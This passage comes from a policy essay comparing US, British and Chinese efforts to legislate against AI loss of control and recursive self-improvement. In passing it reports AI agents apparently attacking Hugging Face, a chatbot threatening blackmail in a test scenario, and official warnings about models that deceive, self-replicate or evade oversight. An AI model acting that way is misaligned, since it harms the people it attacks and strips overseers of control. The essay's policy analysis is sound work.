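Kokotajlo offered the Senate a different test of the companies' promises. If the companies really slow down, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will bend downwards, and outsiders will know that the promises were more than "regulatory capture or safetywashing". METR's October study came too soon after the promises to show whether this had happened. The test is also imperfect, because progress could slow for technical reasons, and a company could slow down sincerely while still favouring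 rules that hurt its rivals. Still, if the companies let outsiders measure the trend, people could use the results to assess the promises instead of arguing about motives.

The July attack is the evidence least open to this suspicion. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and OpenAI then faced a Senate investigation. Legislators who distrust every prediction AI companies make about their future models can still ask what happened in this attack.

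### From bills to law

The new Democratic majorities can pass a bill in the House but need Republican votes to make it law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and no Democrat defected, that would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for strong rules, concedes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the votes for an override aren't there yet.

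Trump might sign a law on AI, since he has said he favours kill switches. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests, in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, that Democrats could align their proposals with the framework the White House published in March. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship, so a law based on it could do little about AI escaping control or improving itself.

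Even if the SAFE draft passed quickly, it might take effect late by its sponsors' own reasoning. Most of it would not apply until 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on self-improvement would probably not apply until September 2028, three months before the date by which Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI will be doing all the research.

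## Britain and China compared

A federal AI law in the United States has to get past a filibuster and a possible presidential veto. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, and China's leaders have no opposition party to persuade. Yet Britain has gone no further than the United States in legislating, and most of what Chinese officials have published about loss of control is guidance. This suggests that divided power is not the main reason for the lack of American legislation.

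### Britain builds an institute and postpones a law

In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what some call superintelligence. He told the public not to lose sleep over it, and argued against rushing to regulate because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet understand. To gain that understanding, he announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models.

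Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) quotes this promise and objects that no bill had followed. According to an October 2025 UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year. The witness expected a narrow bill because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

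When peers (members of the House of Lords) asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to the institute and to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Hansard also records that when an MP asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", the minister answered that the government had delivered 75 per cent of its plan for AI opportunities.

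In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, saying it would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who has long worked on AI policy, complained that this muddled "two distinct concepts". But the institute kept working on loss of control. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords in January 2026 that one of its priorities was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control.

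### What the institute can do without a law

Britain built its expertise by hiring researchers and asking companies for access, which a government can do without legal powers to compel them. By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models under voluntary arrangements. It tells developers what it finds so that they can strengthen their safeguards, and it shares evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its Alignment Project will distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable.

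The testing arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill, which the British government also needs for other reasons. It has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, partly to secure access to their models. Officials who want a company's products and its cooperation with testing are in a weak position to object when it wants to release a model.

At a session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pressed the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on which regulators could block an AI system if someone found a serious risk in it. Narayan cited existing conditions on automated decision-making and said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. He called this, combined with the institute's testing before release, "an appropriate starting position" (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation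 of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Checking an AI system once it is in use can work for a biased hiring program, because a regulator can order the employer to stop using it, but it offers little protection against an irreversible loss of control. The British government's general approach of regulating AI at the point of use is also poorly suited to recursive self-improvement. If a company uses a model only to build the next one, the model has no outside customers, so the regulators for health, finance or broadcasting may never come across it.

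The evidence dilemma described earlier shows why the missing powers matter. In that example, waiting for proof was better than acting early only if the chance of getting proof in time to act was above about 0.81. Suppose the institute has a 90 per cent chance of spotting a real danger early, but ministers then have only an even chance of stopping the model. The chance that waiting works is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, which is far below 0.81. These figures are invented, but the two chances multiply, so better testing cannot make up for a lack of power to act on the results.

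Lord Leong, who answered for the government in one of the Lords debates, defended Britain's choice to put scientific understanding first. Without a shared scientific understanding, he said, "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". That argument was strong in 2023, when the government had few people who could examine a model, but after three years of testing it is a weaker reason for the delay.

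### Two debates in the Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. In his question, which is set out in a House of Lords Library briefing, he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Both men thanked ControlAI for its help.

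Lord Fairfax told the House that companies were developing machines that could improve themselves, according to Hansard (2026). Baroness Ritchie cited a warning from Anthropic's chief scientist that people might lose control when AI could improve itself without human help. In the second debate, Lord Strasburger described a system that designs better successors too quickly for anyone to intervene, and Lord Patel thought the danger would be greatest with "recursive" superintelligence.

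All four spoke at least four months before Anthropic published its figures on automated research, so legislators were willing to repeat the argument about recursive self-improvement before they had measurements to support it. In Washington, the argument entered bills after the figures appeared, so evidence may matter more for drafting laws than for making speeches. Neither minister addressed self-improvement directly, though Lord Leong came closest when he said the government was preparing for "the possibility of rapid AI progress".

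Some of the peers' evidence was shaky. Lord Strasburger said that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. In the larger 2023 survey described above, the comparable share was about 40 per cent. The Bishop of Hereford said that early examples of "super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers, but it was an ordinary chatbot model that had done this, in an invented test scenario. The debates show that the warnings had reached these peers, though often second hand.

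Hansard shows that ten peers spoke before the minister on 29 January. Five favoured a moratorium or prohibition, and the other five opposed the idea or doubted that it could work. None called the danger imaginary. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, accepted that it was real and thought a moratorium highly desirable, but impossible in the short term because President Trump would not regulate AI.

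Lord Markham, also a Conservative, made an argument like the one common in Congress about China, but with North Korea and al-Qaeda as the rivals. He said that nuclear weapons had spread even though they need large facilities that others can see, and that a superintelligence would be much easier to hide. He argued that a moratorium followed only by the West would therefore hand victory to whoever ignored it.

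That argument depends on how hard a superintelligence is to build. Lord Goldsmith had pointed out in the first debate that the most advanced systems need state-of-the-art chips, which depend on scarce specialised machines and are installed in massive data centres. His account better describes how companies build leading models today, and it makes a small terrorist group an unlikely competitor. Lord Markham would have a stronger case if better methods made powerful AI cheap to build.

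Baroness Harding proposed a precedent from British law. In 1984 a committee under Mary Warnock recommended banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, although scientists could then keep them alive for only a couple of days. Parliament adopted the limit, which has lasted for decades. The example shows that legislators can set rules for technology that doesn't exist yet. But a 14-day limit is easy to check, and nobody has an equally clear line for when an AI system is about to escape control. A Warnock-style commission might find one, though it would have to do more than settle what is morally acceptable.

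### What ministers said about superintelligence

In December 2025 Narayan wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 26 January 2026 a minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February Lord Leong said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard).

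These answers are compatible because each minister reported a debate among experts without giving their own estimate. In 2016 the White House committee set the subject aside because experts thought general AI was decades away. By 2026 British ministers were quoting dates four years away, but they reached a similar conclusion about legislation.

Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, spoke to the joint committee in February, just after returning from the summit in New Delhi. He said governments there had concentrated on harms people experience now, such as those to children. He welcomed the change from Bletchley, where he said the discussion had been "a very insular, elite conversation" about "super long-term risk". He was repeating the old complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Calling the risk "super long-term" is hard to reconcile with the 2030 date, which means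 the danger might arrive within four years.

When Lord Hunt asked for a moratorium, Baroness Lloyd did not mention one in her reply. She described the institute's work and then the government's investments, including more than £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. The unit's funding is more than 30 times what the Alignment Project will distribute, although this comparison excludes the institute's own budget.

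### A bill, a committee and a missed deadline

In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment on emergency powers to shut down AI systems. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

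Sobel introduced the bill on the day Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, but he had already announced it in PoliticsHome, so it was not a response to Coxon. There he argued that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield. This presents loss of control as a national security threat. It is also a reply to those who want to win an AI race, since the winner would be in danger too.

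Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the UK government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Ministers therefore accepted part of Sobel's framing but rejected his proposed solution.

Six days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on AI. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* summarises its recommendations, which include:

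- a ban on developing very powerful systems, such as AGI or superintelligence, that may be able to evade human control, with details to follow a public consultation;
- a legal basis for the AI Security Institute, with a duty on developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing;
- an independent regulator that could stop the launch of a system with unacceptable risks.

This goes further than anything British ministers have proposed. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the report also cites OpenAI's July security incident as evidence that AI systems can override instructions. But its three main subjects are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric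 data as examples of what Parliament might ban. It doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, so a journalist who read only the release would have missed the committee's most far-reaching proposal.

Sobel was chairing the committee by September. He had one vote on a committee of up to 12 members from several parties. The committee had been taking evidence since 2025, including from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control a superintelligence (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025)). Still, Sobel had a leading role in both the bill and the report, and ControlAI had also helped with both Lords debates. The four events are therefore weaker evidence of a broad change in Parliament than four independent events would be.

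When the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown that month, Angela Rayner, the communities secretary, said she was pleased that AI companies were "talking about the threats as well as the opportunities", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond to the committee's report has passed without any commitments.

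### What China's leaders and officials have written

In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". He had used the same three adjectives at a similar session in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the phrase didn't begin as a reaction to today's models. The call for warning and emergency systems is better evidence that his concern had grown.

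Some leaders in both countries present safety as a condition for growth. At Davos in January 2025, China's Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't comfortably accelerate without trusting the brakes. Lord Leong made a similar point in the House of Lords, saying that trust "turns safety into growth".

China's official documents are more explicit than its leaders' speeches. TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Its list of ethical risks includes the possibility that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The summit declarations and Western laws described earlier are less vivid. Version 2.0, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. Both versions are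 guidance and set no penalties.

TC260 had come close to the argument about recursive self-improvement even earlier, in its 2024 security requirements for generative AI, where it told companies to treat with caution any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". This covers only part of the argument, because a model that modifies itself need not build a better successor. The passage appears in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of public statements from both countries. Wasil is the campaigner who briefed congressional aides in 2023.

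### The scientists

Chinese scientists argued that AI could escape control or improve itself before officials put the argument in writing. Fang Binxing, known abroad for his leading part in building China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI systems that harmed people to protect their own "right to survive" would be a disaster for humanity. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked why a superintelligence should treat people kindly if people don't treat other forms of life kindly.

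Several leading Chinese scientists also took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings with Western colleagues. A statement from the 2023 meeting recommended red lines that, if crossed, would require people to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed a 2024 statement with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others, warning that misuse and loss of control could pose existential risks "within our lifetimes".

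Wasil and Durgin searched for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are. They describe those who raise existential risk as an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. They also gave priority to officials and to institutions that regularly advise the government, which makes it plausible that scientists' views reach officials but doesn't document it. In 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work, which shows that Yao was in good standing with the leadership, but it isn't publicly known whether the two ever discussed AI escaping control.

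### Sincere, diplomatic or about political control?

Chinese statements about controlling AI could express real concern about runaway systems, serve China's diplomacy, or reflect the party's wish to control what people read and write. These motives are compatible, and the party's desire for control also gives it a reason to fear AI that nobody can control.

Diplomacy clearly explains part of China's position. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese government called for tests based on levels of risk, but also for open sharing of AI technology and a role for every country in governing it. China faces American limits on advanced chips, so it benefits if others accept those principles. It also did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. But diplomacy doesn't easily explain TC260's warning about self-replicating models, because it appeared in a technical document for Chinese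 companies.

The same document contains the best evidence that political control comes first. A company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in one day. For models that might deceive people or copy themselves, it only has to pay close attention and be cautious. The difference may partly reflect what officials know how to measure, since a company can count forbidden questions more easily than it can detect deception. American legislators also tend to start with dangers they have a remedy for.

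In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means that China can supply and run a system without depending on foreigners. Baroness Kidron used "control" in a similar sense in the January debate, when she warned that Britain was handing critical decisions to American suppliers whose systems it could not inspect or leave. Counting every use of "controllable" as concern about runaway AI would overestimate that concern in both countries.

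The wording about deception and self-replication has no obvious use in censorship or trade, so at least some of the experts who draft China's standards probably take loss of control seriously, though it is much less certain that Xi does.

Outsiders have little way of finding out what Chinese officials think of these arguments. Britain publishes transcripts of opponents questioning ministers, so anyone can see what a minister avoids, while China publishes summaries of Politburo sessions that leave out disagreement. No survey asks Chinese security officials the questions put to the American practitioners, and a scientist who thinks the leadership is careless has good reason not to say so in public. British records are also incomplete, because the institute reports its most serious findings privately to security bodies.

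Talks between governments could provide better evidence. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is important, but it covers only decisions that governments might delegate to AI and does not address the risk of AI escaping human control.

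The dialogue on AI that the two countries announced in September 2026 is potentially broader. Even if neither side trusts the other's motives, it could become the back channel that players in RAND's crisis exercise wanted. But agreeing to talk requires little of either country. A promise by China or the United States to report escapes by its own models, or to let outsiders check that it is keeping to a limit on training, would be much stronger evidence of concern.

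### How far the arguments got

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought the arguments to officials | Company heads and staff, researchers, campaigners | Company heads in 2023; later ControlAI and its supporters in Parliament | Senior scientists at universities and state institutes |
| Main framing | Public safety against the race with China | National security, and trust as a condition for growth | Safe, reliable and controllable development |
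| Loss of control | In state laws, federal bills and a voluntary accord | In declarations and ministers' answers; no law | In national guidance; no known law |
| Recursive self-improvement | In several federal bills since June 2026 | In peers' speeches; ministers avoid it | Partly, as a warning about models that modify themselves |

The American, British and Chinese governments have all put some version of the loss-of-control argument into an official text, the fourth degree of uptake, but none is known to have turned it into binding rules for developers. Divided power can explain why Congress has passed no such law, but it can't explain the lack of one in Britain, where the governing party promised a law and had the votes to pass it. It also can't explain China, where officials have imposed detailed rules on what chatbots may say.

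A more likely common cause is that all three governments want the economic and strategic benefits of AI and fear they would lose them under strict rules. British ministers say so openly. Three countries are too few to prove this explanation. Britain also has a further reason to hesitate, because American companies provide most of the leading models and a British ban would not stop them from building such models in the United States.

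The comparison also suggests that who makes the argument affects what follows. Sunak took up the subject himself and could create an institute within days of announcing it. ControlAI, working from outside the government, obtained signatures, debates and a bill that ministers declined to support. In China, where scientists work closely with the bodies that write standards, a standards committee included the argument in its framework. In each country, the people who accepted the argument used the powers they already had, and in Britain those who could have passed a law were not among its strongest supporters.
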